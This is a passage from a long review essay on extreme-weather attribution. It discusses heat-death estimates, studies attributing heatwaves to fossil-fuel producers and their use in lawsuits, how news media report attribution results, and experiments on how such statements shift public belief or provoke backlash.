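The last row is lower because warming also prevented some deaths on cool summer days, especially in northern Europe. It estimates the net effect of warming on summer deaths, while the main estimate covers only deaths from heat. Neither includes winter deaths. The 95% range alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

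By 2026 the Met Office had joined the British researchers. In July they published an estimate of heat deaths in two record-breaking heatwaves in England and Wales, according to The Ecologist's *Our climate change casualties*. LSHTM's *More than 2,700 excess deaths estimated in England and Wales* (2026) gives about 550 deaths for the nine days in May and 2,200 for the eleven days in June. The researchers attributed 42% of the total to climate change, but the share was lower in June (38%) than in May (59%) even though June was hotter, the same pattern as in the imaginary city.

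### Modelled deaths and recorded deaths

All these rapid death figures are estimates based on the temperatures. For the 854 cities, the team had no death records for the summer of 2025, so it assumed a constant daily death rate based on earlier years. The mortality curves came from deaths up to 2019, so the estimates will be too high if people have since learned to cope better with heat, or if the pandemic killed many of those most at risk. The constant death rate may make them too low, because deaths usually peak during heatwaves. An error in that rate would change the number of deaths but not the percentage due to climate change.

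On 30 July the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published a provisional estimate, based on recorded deaths, of 2,877 heat deaths in England during the 2026 heatwaves, with 753 in May and 2,124 in June. LSHTM added the estimate to its own announcement. The model's total of about 2,750 was close, and its June figure was within 4%. But its May figure was more than a quarter too low, even though it included Wales and the agency's did not. The curve may underestimate the danger of heat early in the year, before people have adjusted to it, although one heatwave is not enough to show this.

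Other methods agree less well. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British non-profit organisation, publicised a separate rapid analysis of the June heatwave, which estimated more than 20,000 deaths in Europe and 862 in the UK between 22 and 28 June (Redmond-King, 2026, *European heatwave*). The shorter period probably explains only part of the gap between 862 and the 2,200 that the LSHTM team estimated for England and Wales. The European total covers all deaths from the heatwave, including those that would have happened without warming.

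Recorded deaths can test only the estimated total of heat deaths. Nobody can count the deaths in a world without emissions, so the estimated share due to climate change depends on the mortality curve and on the estimate of how much warming raised the temperature. The UKHSA figures support the mortality curve, at least for June, but don't test the temperature estimate.

### Attributing heatwaves to companies

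Allen and the barrister Richard Lord had already pointed to possible defendants in their 2004 *Nature* commentary. HealthDay's *Human Activity Tied to Deadly Heat Waves* (2004) quotes them as writing that a substantial part of the extra carbon dioxide in the air might be traced to the products of "only a few dozen major companies". Researchers have since used company production records going back to 1854 to compile the emissions of these "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement.

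Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, linked 180 of these producers to individual heatwaves. They began with 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 in an international disaster database, whose coverage is uneven, with only nine from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. They then used a version of WWA's method to analyse the 213 that passed their statistical tests. They found climate change had made the median heatwave about 20 times as likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times as likely in 2010–2019.

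They next ran a simplified climate model with all emissions, then reran it leaving out one producer's emissions at a time. Of the 1.30°C of global warming by 2023, the 180 producers accounted for 0.67°C, and the 14 largest for half of that. The researchers could then work out how much each producer had raised the temperature and probability of each heatwave.

Probability is hard to divide up in this way. It climbs steeply as the climate warms, so removing a company from today's climate usually makes more difference than adding the same company to a cooler one. Quilcaille and colleagues calculated both and took the average, which they call Pₑ. They then expressed the emitter's effect as

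PRₑ = 1 + Pₑ/P0

where P0 is the heatwave's probability in the preindustrial climate. By this measure, the emissions of the former Soviet Union, the largest producer, made 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely. Even the smallest of the 180, Elgaugol, did so for 16.

These ratios are enormous mostly because P0 is close to zero, as it was for the Siberian heat of 2020. Suppose a heatwave has a 2% chance today and had a one-in-a-billion chance before industrialisation. A company credited with one thousandth of today's probability would have made the heatwave about 20,000 times as likely. Carbon Brief reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, but made the 213 only 0.04°C hotter on average. The temperature increase is a much better measure of the company's contribution.

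Quilcaille and his co-authors write that a small producer's emissions alone would have made such heatwaves possible. Their calculation does not quite support this, because half of each producer's contribution is calculated for a climate that everyone else has already warmed. Scientific American also notes that many estimates for single companies are very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

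### Putting a price on the heat

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated economic losses from extreme heat rather than changes in the odds of an event. They removed one company's emissions at a time from a simple climate model and translated the change in global temperature into a change in the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year. They then used a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the losses. In tropical regions, one extra degree on those five days reduces growth by more than a percentage point, though the economy recovers within two or three years. Temperate regions lose much less.

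Callahan and Mankin concluded that heat caused by 111 carbon majors cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, from about 0.025°C of global warming. The estimates for single heatwaves are much weaker. Chevron's emissions cost France about $3 billion in 2003, with a range of $50 million to $7 billion, and the range for Russia in 2010 includes a small gain. These estimates apply an average relationship across many places and years to one country in one year, so they can't capture what was unusual about that disaster.

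### Customers, governments and competitors

Both teams attribute the emissions from burning a company's products to the company, although drivers burned the petrol and governments may have subsidised it or declined to tax it. Quilcaille and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could divide the same emissions among countries or individuals. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, puts the United States' share of global warming at about 17%, China's at 12% and the European Union's at 10%. Each division can be correct, but adding a company's share to its country's would count some emissions twice. Several of the carbon majors are also states, and the largest emitter among those states no longer exists.

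Climate models can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide affected a heatwave, whoever emitted it, but not whether the producer, the customer or the government should be held responsible. Callahan and Mankin argue for choosing producers because of how oil companies behaved. They write that the companies had accurately predicted warming since the 1970s and then publicly cast doubt on it. They compare them to a drug maker that fails to warn of side effects. The argument is reasonable, but a judge would have to weigh it against the benefits of cheap energy, which their $28 trillion damage estimate leaves out.

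An emitter's bill also depends on the year from which emissions are counted. For an emitter responsible for 5% of the total, the bill is $4.2 trillion counting from 1850. It falls to $3.3 trillion from 1977, the date of ExxonMobil's first reported successful forecast, and to $2.5 trillion from 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus.

Callahan and Mankin's counterfactual removes a company's emissions but leaves the rest of the oil trade unchanged. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the missing oil, so Chevron's absence would have prevented less warming than the model estimates.

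### In court

Civil courts usually hold a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's actions, so they could not blame any single company for a whole heatwave. Callahan and Mankin estimate that the five largest emitters together added 0.11°C to the hottest days in France in 2003. At most, a plaintiff could claim for the extra harm caused by that added heat.

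In 2023 Multnomah County in Oregon sued ExxonMobil and other companies over the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. It asked for more than $50 million for the heatwave, $1.5 billion for future damage and $50 billion for adaptation. In the complaint, which Callahan and Mankin quote, the county calls the heat "a direct and foreseeable result" of the companies' decision to sell as much fossil fuel as they could. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the county also cited a rapid attribution study that had found the heatwave virtually impossible without climate change. The defendants replied that nobody can trace global emissions to a particular source. The two sides then argued over which court should hear the case, and in June 2024 a federal court sent it back to state court.

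Courts had decided most such cases on procedural grounds by late 2025, so they had hardly tested the science. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere, and none had led to liability damages. The law was moving somewhat in the plaintiffs' favour. Gizmodo reports that a German high court ruled in May 2025 that major emitters can be liable for climate impacts, and that in July the International Court of Justice said states that fail to prevent climate harm may owe compensation. Quilcaille told *Nature* that as a scientist he could not assign legal responsibility, only show that each producer had contributed.

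Wickersham and Matusovsky (2025), in *The Evidentiary Admissibility of Extreme Weather Event Attribution Opinions*, argue that American judges should not let juries hear attribution evidence based on WWA's method. Both work for the law firm Alston & Bird, and Wickersham specialises in environmental litigation. They object that the method relies too much on judgement and that its error rate can't be measured because nobody can observe the world without emissions. The first objection has some force, because the choice of event can change a PR considerably. The second is too sweeping, because researchers can test parts of the calculation. For example, the UKHSA's death figures provided a test of the mortality curve.

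## How attribution results enter news coverage

Surveys in 40 countries in 2020 found that people mostly got their information about climate change from the news media (Painter, Ettinger and colleagues, *Is it climate change?*, 2021). WWA therefore tries to publish while reporters are still asking what caused a disaster. According to the encyclopedia article *Extreme event attribution*, Friederike Otto has said the aim is to give an answer "within the news time frame", which she put at two weeks after the event. *Friederike Otto assesses the role of climate change in extreme weather events* (Physics Today, 2026) reports that the group still works to roughly that timetable.

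A fast finding is also easier to use, because a reporter already writing about a flood can add a paragraph on climate change with little extra work.

### How results reach reporters

Otto told Imperial College London that World Weather Attribution (WWA) produced a factsheet on the 2015 European heatwave within a couple of days, but that the media "didn't really know what to make of the figures" and ignored it. For its next study, the group also wrote a scientific paper. WWA now issues a media release and holds a press briefing for each study, and its *Reporting guide for journalists* is available in 16 languages. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, a WWA partner, finds that few parts of its own work interest the international media more than the attribution studies.

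Other organisations pass the results on to news outlets, as Painter and his colleagues describe for the European heatwaves of 2019. A campaign group promoted WWA's studies to journalists in some countries. The Science Media Centre in London sent British reporters quotes from scientists, and newspapers copied some of them word for word. Several French news sites took many of their articles from the news agency AFP. One sentence by a press officer or an agency reporter can therefore appear on many sites, along with any mistake in it.

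### Studies of the coverage

Reporters covering the California drought of 2011–2017 had many attribution studies to choose from. In *Natural Variability or Climate Change?*, Osaka and Bellamy list eleven prominent ones, all published between 2014 and 2017. Five found a human influence, four found none and two were uncertain. Most of the teams that found an influence had studied heat and dryness together, while most of those that found none had studied rainfall or sea temperatures.

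In a 2020 paper, Shannon Osaka and colleagues examined how the press handled this disagreement. Of 26 articles that discussed attribution, 22 mentioned disagreement or uncertainty, according to Osaka's slides summarising the results, *How do journalists portray extreme events and climate change?* The sample is small, and for this drought the emphasis on uncertainty was accurate. But the finding counts against Otto and colleagues' claim that conflicting studies have not so far caused the confusion some people feared. Osaka suggests that rapid, collaborative studies could reduce this kind of coverage, though a single early answer might also hide a real disagreement.

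Scientists disagree much less about heat. Painter and colleagues cite a count in which 92% of 132 attribution studies of extreme heat found that climate change had made it more likely or more severe. In 2019 WWA published one study on 2 July, four days after the end of a heatwave in France, and another on 2 August, after a second heatwave across western Europe.

Painter's team collected 2,447 articles about these heatwaves that 20 popular news sites in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published between June and September. Of these, 267 (11%) linked the heat to climate change. Fifty of those 267 cited World Weather Attribution (WWA), or 19% of the articles that made the link and 2% of the total.

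The share of articles linking the heat to climate change was 27% in the UK and 7% in France, where the sites published far more articles, many of them about local effects. It reached 62% at the *Guardian*, while the Dutch paper *De Telegraaf* mentioned climate change in one article out of 92. A target of 100% would not be sensible, since the *Telegraph* and the *Mail* also ran pieces on what to wear in the heat, where a paragraph on emissions would have been out of place.

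Articles that linked heatwaves to climate change mostly did so accurately. General statements about trends appeared in 85% of them, and only 5% used causal language, often about the warming trend rather than the heatwave itself. Statements about likelihood appeared in 70%, but this category included general remarks about future heatwaves, so the share that used an attribution result was much lower. Nearly three quarters of the 219 quotes about the link came from climate and weather experts, and only two quotes denied or seriously questioned it. The old claim that no single event can be attributed to climate change had almost disappeared.

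The findings from India were more mixed. Reuters Institute's *Reporting extreme weather* describes a study by Painter and others of about 150 articles and ten videos on the country's 2022 heatwave. The share of heatwave articles that mentioned climate change ranged from 3% to 14% across groups of outlets. Two attribution studies, from WWA and the UK's Met Office, appeared in 18% of the English-language sample and 26% of the Hindi one. But 67% of the Hindi articles said outright that climate change had caused the heatwave, compared with 19% of the English ones. The researchers blamed such inaccuracies partly on language constraints and a lack of resources.

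Later counts mostly come from organisations that want more coverage of climate change. The American watchdog Media Matters examined extreme weather coverage on the main US television networks. *Communicating Extreme Weather Attribution* (Jain, 2025) gives figures for disaster coverage in nine Asian countries, the lowest for India and the highest for Pakistan. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit searched British national newspapers during the record heat of June 2026 (Vowell, 2026, *Three in four UK newspaper articles on record-breaking heatwave didn’t mention climate*).

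| Coverage | Items counted | Share mentioning climate change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European heatwaves, 2019 | 2,447 articles | 11% | Painter and colleagues |
| The same, UK sites only | 333 articles | 27% | Painter and colleagues |
| US network television, 1–14 May 2024 | 118 segments | 2% | Media Matters |
| Disasters, Indian media | 13,944 articles | 21% | Jain |
| Disasters, Pakistani media | 4,027 articles | 46% | Jain |
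| UK newspapers, 22–28 June 2026 | Articles mentioning a heatwave or extreme heat | 28% | Vowell |

The British figures for 2019 and 2026 are almost the same. At the *Mail*, the share of heatwave articles that mentioned climate change was 19% in 2019 and about 20% in 2026, according to the magazine Geographical. The two counts are not strictly comparable because they covered different outlets and used different methods. Painter's team removed irrelevant articles and read the rest, whereas the 2026 researchers searched for keywords, so a sports report that mentioned the heatwave in passing would have counted as failing to mention climate change. Still, there is no sign that seven more years of rapid studies made British newspapers much more likely to mention climate change when covering a heatwave.

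The published figures from 2024 to 2026 also do not include how often stories cited an attribution study. Hopke and Wozniak (2025), who examined British coverage of the 2022 heatwave, write that how often journalists link heat to climate change is understudied.

### Does rapid attribution make climate change newsworthy?

Rapid attribution might prompt additional stories about climate change, add a climate explanation to stories that would have run anyway, or make reporters' existing explanations more accurate. The evidence is best for the added explanation, and even that effect looks small.

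The argument that rapid studies generate extra stories rests on when the coverage appeared. In 2019, most mentions of WWA's two studies came around their release dates, and some followed in later weeks, so the releases were news, at least briefly. But a slow study can also make the news on the day it appears, as the study of the 2003 heatwave did. Comparing coverage of the 2019 team's rapid work with coverage of the peer-reviewed version, published in August 2020, would have been a good test of what speed adds, but Painter's sample ended in September 2019, too early to include the second version.

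Hot weather also prompts climate stories on its own. Painter and his co-authors cite an analysis by Pianta and Sisco of 1.7 million online articles in the European Union, which found that the media paid more attention to climate change when temperatures were higher than in recent years. The analysis did not account for other influences, such as United Nations summits, but it suggests that some of the stories from the summer of 2019 would have appeared without attribution studies.

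Attribution seems to be losing its novelty. Osaka reports that attribution alone no longer interests her newspaper's readers much, and that journalists now use it as material for larger stories. A theory of news values would predict this, because a result that comes out the same way for nearly every heatwave is no longer surprising. Osaka thinks estimates of deaths and damage could give reporters something new.

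In the 2019 figures, only 50 heatwave articles cited WWA, so at most 50 gained a climate explanation directly from the group. If all 50 would have run without WWA's work but not mentioned climate change, the share of heatwave articles making the link would have been 8.9% instead of 10.9%. The true difference was probably smaller, since some of those reporters would have made the link anyway. The *Guardian* was already doing so before WWA published.

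This calculation leaves out indirect effects, which could be larger. Reporters and weather forecasters who have read earlier studies may mention climate change without citing them. Reporters can also reuse a study's result when covering a later disaster. On 23 July 2019, Mail Online used WWA's result for the June heatwave in a story about the July one. HEATED's *The media is still falling short on climate* tells journalists that they do not need to wait for a new study before linking extreme heat to carbon pollution.

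The disappearance of the old formula fits the idea that reporters learned from attribution studies what they could safely write, but they could also have learned it from the IPCC or their national weather service. The Hindi articles cited attribution studies more often than the English ones did but also used causal language far more, so having a study available does not guarantee careful wording.

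None of these content studies compared coverage of similar disasters with and without a rapid analysis. A simple comparison would mislead, because WWA picks disasters that do a lot of harm, which get more coverage anyway. But the group lacks the staff to study every disaster that meets its criteria, so researchers could compare the disasters it studied with the eligible ones it did not, looking at coverage before and after each analysis was released.

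### Lost ranges and stronger verbs

In 2016, WMO's *(Un)Natural Disasters* warned that many people had picked up the old formula, while others blamed climate change for events without clear evidence. According to the Reuters Institute, WWA lists similar mistakes by journalists: ignoring climate change, blaming it without evidence, and treating it as the only cause.

News stories can also omit the margin of error. WWA's August 2019 study of a European heatwave estimated that climate change had made such heat about 100 times as likely in France and the Netherlands, and at least ten times. For the UK and Germany, the estimate was about ten times, and at least three. The University of Oxford's *Turning extreme weather events into teachable moments for climate action* gives "European heatwave made up to 100 times more likely" as an example of a finding that draws media interest. That phrase keeps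 the highest central estimate and drops the lower bounds, which held up better. The peer-reviewed version a year later put the increase at a factor of at least two to three for the UK and three for Germany.

Reporters in 2019 often mentioned uncertainty, but usually in words rather than numbers. A quarter of the articles that linked the heat to climate change included a caveat, for example that linking a single event to climate change is complicated. Readers can learn from such a caveat that scientists are cautious, but not whether the true figure might be three or 100. Only two of the 90 British articles used the term "return period" or "return time", though some explained the idea without it.

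Reporters are not always the ones who turn "more likely" into "caused". According to Vowell, WWA's study of the June 2026 heat found climate change "unequivocally to blame", which would have given a journalist good reason to write "caused by climate change". That wording is defensible for heat that was virtually impossible in a cooler climate, if "cause" means a necessary cause as Hannart and colleagues defined it. It would be wrong for a rainstorm that warming had made 10% heavier. Jain and Mannix, in advice for reporters that draws on WWA's guide, recommend asking whether the climate crisis made an event more likely rather than whether it caused the event.

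### Disasters without a study or a story

Cyclone Nargis killed more than 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, but nobody published an attribution study of it until WWA's tenth-anniversary review of the deadliest disasters of the previous two decades. Otto and colleagues point out that the main international disaster database contains almost no African heatwaves, so nobody knows how many people die in them. A group that chooses events by the harm they do can easily miss a disaster whose deaths nobody has counted. Even if the group studies such a disaster, short weather records may prevent a clear result.

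Editors in rich countries then ignore many of the remaining disasters. Of the 118 segments in the Media Matters sample, three covered events outside the United States, one on floods in Afghanistan and two on floods in Brazil. Journalists in the affected countries may be much more interested. Jain's 46% for Pakistan is well above any of Painter's European averages, though Jain counted all disasters and Painter counted only heat. Political leanings also matter, since in Osaka's experience more conservative outlets almost never report attribution studies.

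### Does the climate explanation crowd out others?

Myanna Lahsen and Jesse Ribot worry about news coverage that blames disasters on climate change. In *Politics of attributing extreme events and disasters to climate change* (2022), they argue that weather becomes a disaster because people were already poor or badly protected, and that blaming the climate can draw attention away from the political decisions that left them that way. A mayor who neglected flood defences, for example, has an obvious reason to blame emissions instead. In *How we frame the climate crisis matters*, they write that research on the human role in climate extremes must not crowd out work on the social and political causes of vulnerability. They do not dispute the science, and Pielke, in *The Politics of Our Climate Attribution Obsession*, quotes them calling it an important effort that they would never diminish.

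Painter and his co-authors cite an earlier study of two disasters in India in 2015, which found that politicians and campaign groups supplied 44% of the quotes about the climate link, often without mentioning the science. In Europe in 2019, they supplied 15%. Lahsen, de Azevedo Couto and Lorenzoni (2019), in *When climate change is not blamed*, studied Brazilian newspaper coverage of two national disasters and concluded that the usual advice to stress the role of climate does not suit every country.

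WWA's defenders reply that its studies also cover vulnerability, which Otto and her co-authors call the most important development in attribution in 20 years. This reply is stronger now than when Lahsen and Ribot were writing. In *Integrating a disaster displacement dimension in climate change attribution*, Thalheimer, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) argued that attribution studies had not yet dealt with vulnerability systematically. WWA adopted a more regular procedure for reviewing vulnerability in 2023.

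News coverage may not mention vulnerability even when the attribution report does. WWA can say that climate change made a flood twice as likely, but it describes the drains and housing mostly in words, without a figure for a headline. Joshua Ettinger, who led the focus groups behind the University of Oxford article, thinks the problem lies more in the stories people tell about disasters than in the method, and he urges communicators to describe local preparation as well.

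Coverage of the 2022 heatwave in India suggests that the two explanations can appear together. Journalists there regularly wrote about emergency responses, disaster planning and vulnerability. By contrast, Jain and Mannix cite studies of Australian disasters, such as the Black Summer bushfires, which found that reporters often wrote about human triumph or the unstoppable power of nature and much less about the failure to adapt. Journalists can evidently leave out vulnerability even when nobody is using climate change as an excuse.

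## What attribution statements do to belief and worry in experiments

To measure how attribution statements affect readers, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. Counting articles can show what journalists wrote about a heatwave, but not how readers responded. Surveying people who happened to have read an attribution result would not isolate its effect either, because people who follow climate news tend to be worried already.

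### One heatwave and eight texts

In July 2023 more than 85% of Americans experienced temperatures above 90°F (32°C). About two months later Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*, showed 3,902 American adults one of eight short texts. One group read about cheetahs. Another read a description of the heatwave that did not mention climate change. The other six groups read the same description plus the Climate Shift Index result for that month, in one of these forms:

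- the standard wording, "at least 5 times more likely"
- the same ratio as a percentage, "at least 400% more likely"
- a change in frequency, from once every five years to at least once a year
- the standard wording and an explanation of how warming and a "heat dome" produced the heat
- the standard wording and an explanation of how scientists compare today's world with one without emissions
- the standard wording and both explanations

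Before and after reading, participants rated how much more likely climate change had made the heatwave, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The percentage wording raised this belief the most (d = 0.17 compared with the cheetah text). The measure d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen reader of the percentage wording will give a higher answer than a randomly chosen reader of the cheetah text about 55% of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

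Before reading anything, 53% of participants thought climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The percentage wording raised that share by 6 percentage points, about one point more than the standard wording did.

The messages also changed what people thought about heatwaves in general. The version with both explanations raised by 9 percentage points the share who thought climate change was making American heatwaves a lot or extremely more likely. The standard wording raised it by only half a point less, so the two extra paragraphs of science added very little. For a diffuse hazard, this change in general beliefs is the more important result, because people took a number about one month's weather as information about the underlying danger.

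The group that read a description of the heatwave that didn't mention climate change also became more convinced of the link, though less so than the groups that read an attribution result. Thomas-Walters and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the description reminded people of news stories that had made the connection. The survey may also have contributed, since everyone had answered questions about climate change and the heatwave a few minutes earlier and could easily guess why the subject had come up again.

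Support for government action hardly changed. The standard wording had no detectable effect on whether people thought the federal government should do more to protect the public from heatwaves caused by climate change. Two other versions increased support slightly, the one about frequency (d = 0.07) and the one explaining how warming produced the heat. But if none of the seven texts about the heatwave had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of them would pass the usual significance test by chance. The frequency wording was also among the weaker ones at changing beliefs, which makes its effect on policy support harder to explain. Thomas-Walters and colleagues call for more research on whether the difference holds up. In the meantime, they suggest that communicators choose their wording according to whether they mainly want to improve knowledge or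 build support for government action.

### A larger test in three countries

Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather in India*, tested similar messages on 10,813 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and June 2024. One group again read about cheetahs, and another read a paragraph about the damage from heatwaves and floods. Four more groups read that paragraph with an added sentence in which scientists say that climate change made either heatwaves or floods "at least 3 times more likely" or "at least 200% more likely" in 2023. The two figures are equivalent, since an increase of 200% is a tripling.

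Each of the four sentences raised the share of people who thought climate change had made the year's extreme weather a lot or extremely more likely, by 4.5 to 6.1 points. The largest effect was d = 0.14. The paragraph without the added sentence had an effect of d = 0.06, so a little under half of that effect came from reading about dangerous weather and the rest came from the claim about climate change.

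None of these messages concerned a particular disaster, so an editor could have printed them on any day of 2024 without waiting for a study. The general sentence changed belief by about as much as the sentence about July 2023 did in the earlier experiment. This casts some doubt on the view that attributing a specific event is especially persuasive, but the two experiments used different samples and questions, so only a direct comparison could show whether it is.

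People who had read only that climate change made heatwaves more likely also became more convinced that it had made floods more likely, and vice versa. Thomas-Walters and colleagues present this as an advantage for communicators, but it is also a reason for caution. Attribution is much less certain for heavy rain than for heat, and no single ratio could describe every flood in a year. The flood statement was therefore a much bolder claim than the heat statement, yet participants believed it just as readily. An experiment of this kind shows that people accept what scientists are said to have found, but not that they can tell a strong finding from a weak one.

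### The ceiling in India

All four sentences had a statistically significant effect on the main question in Britain and the United States, but in India only the percentage version for heatwaves did (d = 0.11). Thomas-Walters and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a ceiling effect, in which participants who have already answered "extremely" cannot give a higher answer. Before they read anything, 82% of the Indian participants gave one of the top two answers, compared with 59% of the British and 55% of the Americans.

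Suppose the sentence is equally persuasive in the United States and India, convincing one in eight of the people who were unconvinced before. The share of believers would rise by almost 6 points in the United States, where 45% were unconvinced. In India, where 18% were, it would rise by about 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Other results fit this explanation. Across all three countries, the sentence that gave the heatwave figure as "3 times" had an effect of 0.20 on people whose belief in the link was initially weak and 0.06 on people whose belief was strong. The percentage version had about twice the effect on people who seldom heard about extreme weather in the media as on those who often did. Among Americans in the 2024 experiment, the effects were largest on people who were moderately concerned about climate change.

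But the ceiling in the Indian results may reflect the sample more than the country. The researchers recruited participants online, so they could not reach people without internet access. Other surveys they cite found that most Indians say they know little or nothing about climate change, although a majority accept it after hearing a short definition. An attribution statement might have a larger effect on the people the experiment missed.

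### Does the number matter?

The case for quick, quantified studies depends on a number persuading people better than a general remark. The best-known support comes from a 2021 focus group study led by Joshua Ettinger at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford, participants felt that a specific result, such as a British heatwave made "4 times more likely", showed that the science was robust. It also caught their attention more than a statement, without a figure, that climate change had made the heatwave more likely.

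Participants reacted more strongly to larger numbers. They found "17 times" more shocking than "4 times", and "a 300% increase" more shocking than "4 times", although a 300% increase is the same as 4 times. They found statements about likelihood easier to understand than statements about magnitude. They took an unexpected interest in the counterfactual, and one compared the simulated world without emissions to *The Little Prince*, whose hero visits other planets. Hearing how scientists had reached a result made participants more confident in it.

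Focus groups are good for learning how people reason about a message, but participants are poor judges of what will change their own minds, and they hear each other's answers. Randomised experiments have since tested two of their preferences. Percentages, which the focus groups preferred to multiples, did slightly better in the 2024 experiment (d = 0.08) but had no significant advantage in the 2026 experiment, which had more than three times as many people in each group. The focus groups also liked explanations of the science, but these added little in the 2024 experiment.

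Percentages have no reliable advantage over multiples, which is probably a good thing. If "400%" persuades people better than "5 times", it is probably because 400 looks bigger than 5, and a scientist who chose it for that reason would be exploiting a misunderstanding.

Neither experiment tested the focus groups' central claim that a precise figure works better than a vague statement. Every message about climate change contained a figure, so no participants read only that climate change had made the heatwave more likely, which a reporter can write without a new study. The experiments also didn't vary how soon after the heatwave participants read the result. Participants in 2024 read about a heatwave that had ended two months earlier, and there was no comparison group that read the same result within days. Precise figures and speed are the two features that distinguish rapid attribution from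 ordinary climate communication.

### Findings of backlash

Neither experiment found that the messages made anyone less convinced, but Hai and Perlman (2022) found what looks like the opposite in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*. They began by asking why many American politicians still hesitate to link disasters to climate change in their press releases, even though the science has become stronger. In their survey experiment on a representative sample of American adults, when a politician linked wildfires to climate change, Republicans thought the politician less capable of dealing with weather disasters and became less supportive of efforts to protect against similar disasters in future.

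The second finding is more worrying. A firebreak works regardless of what warmed the forest, so a Republican who doubts climate change has no practical reason to want fewer firebreaks after hearing the claim.

Graham Dixon, Olivia Bullock and Dinah Adams, then at Ohio State University, tested news stories instead of politicians. According to The Conversation's *Extreme weather news may not change climate change skeptics' minds*, they recruited 1,504 people in autumn 2017 and gave them articles about hurricanes, wildfires or blizzards that either stressed climate change or left it out. Each participant lived where the disaster in their article was likely to happen. The researchers then asked 11 questions about resistance to the article, such as whether readers had wanted to "argue back".

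Climate sceptics, liberal or conservative, were more resistant to articles that stressed climate change than to articles that did not. Sceptics who resisted more also tended to see the disaster as less severe. The same articles made the disaster seem more severe to people who accepted climate change. Psychologists explain this pattern as motivated reasoning, the habit of judging new information by whether it fits what one already believes.

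The Conversation concludes that such stories may make sceptics more sceptical, but the study did not show that anyone's view of climate change had hardened. The researchers measured irritation with an article and the perceived severity of a hazard. Some of the arguing back may have been reasonable, since scientists are much less confident in attributing blizzards than heat. However, the reaction did not differ significantly between the three hazards.

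An earlier experiment did measure both. Chapman and Lickel (2016), in *Climate Change and Disasters*, gave 211 Americans an article about a famine in sub-Saharan Africa caused by severe droughts. About half read a version that linked the droughts to climate change, and they were much more likely to think that people had caused the disaster (d = 0.83). This effect is about five times the largest one on the main question in Thomas-Walters' experiments, probably because nobody had an existing opinion about the famine. Yet scepticism about climate change itself was practically the same in both groups.

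Strong sceptics were more inclined to blame the victims, and to doubt that donations would reach them, if the article mentioned climate change. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored 3.54 for reasons to withhold aid if it did and 3.02 if it did not. People who firmly accepted climate change scored lower with the mention (2.31) than without it (2.61), though that difference could be chance. Chapman and Lickel call this "second-order" motivated reasoning, because the victims' need has no logical connection with what caused the drought. The sample was small, and participants only answered questions about donating.

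### Messenger, audience or design

The messenger may help explain the different results. Thomas-Walters' texts quoted scientists, while Hai and Perlman's came from a politician, and American voters expect a partisan message when a politician mentions climate change. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher quoted in the University of Hamburg's *Linking climate and extreme weather*, argues for finding communicators who can reach people not already convinced. Weather presenters are one candidate. But the messenger cannot be the whole explanation, because the two experiments with news articles also provoked resistance.

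Responses to attribution statements differed less between audiences than might be expected. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* confirms that Democrats link extreme weather to climate change more than Republicans do. Republicans therefore have more room to move in either direction. In 2024 Thomas-Walters and colleagues looked for a backlash among the "Dismissive", the group most hostile to the idea of climate change, and found that every effect was positive, though not all were significant. They found no consistent difference by party.

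However, estimates for small groups are imprecise. The margin of error for the full 2024 sample was about ±0.06. The researchers divided the public into six groups, including the Dismissive. For a sixth of the sample, the margin would be about ±0.15, so the study could have missed a modest backlash among the Dismissive.

Differences in study design probably explain most of the disagreement. Thomas-Walters and colleagues asked mainly whether people believed in the link. Researchers who found backlash asked about a politician's competence, protection against fires, annoyance with an article or aid for the hungry. Both sets of results could be right, because a sceptic might accept that scientists have linked a heatwave to emissions, and so report slightly stronger belief in the link, but still resent the politician who brings it up.

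The policy questions differed too. The 2024 question was about protection from heatwaves "caused by climate change", so everyone saw the link, including those who had read about cheetahs. If merely mentioning climate change puts some Republicans off, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

This disagreement follows an older one. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change produced reactance, the urge to resist pressure, among those who doubted climate change. Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz tried to replicate the finding in a large national sample and rejected it in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019). Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma answered with a paper that has "More Evidence" in its title and appears on a publication list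 at Ohio State University. Leiserowitz is a co-author of both of Thomas-Walters' experiments, and Dixon led the one on hurricanes, wildfires and blizzards. So a good part of the disagreement is between two groups of researchers whose new results match their earlier ones. Hai and Perlman, like Chapman and Lickel, belong to neither group, which makes it less likely that the backlash finding is just one group repeating its own result.

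The findings suggest that publishing an attribution statement will do little harm to people's beliefs about climate change but might make sceptics somewhat less willing to help the victims. This second risk is greatest when a politician delivers the statement while asking for money to protect people.

### From belief to worry, policy and action

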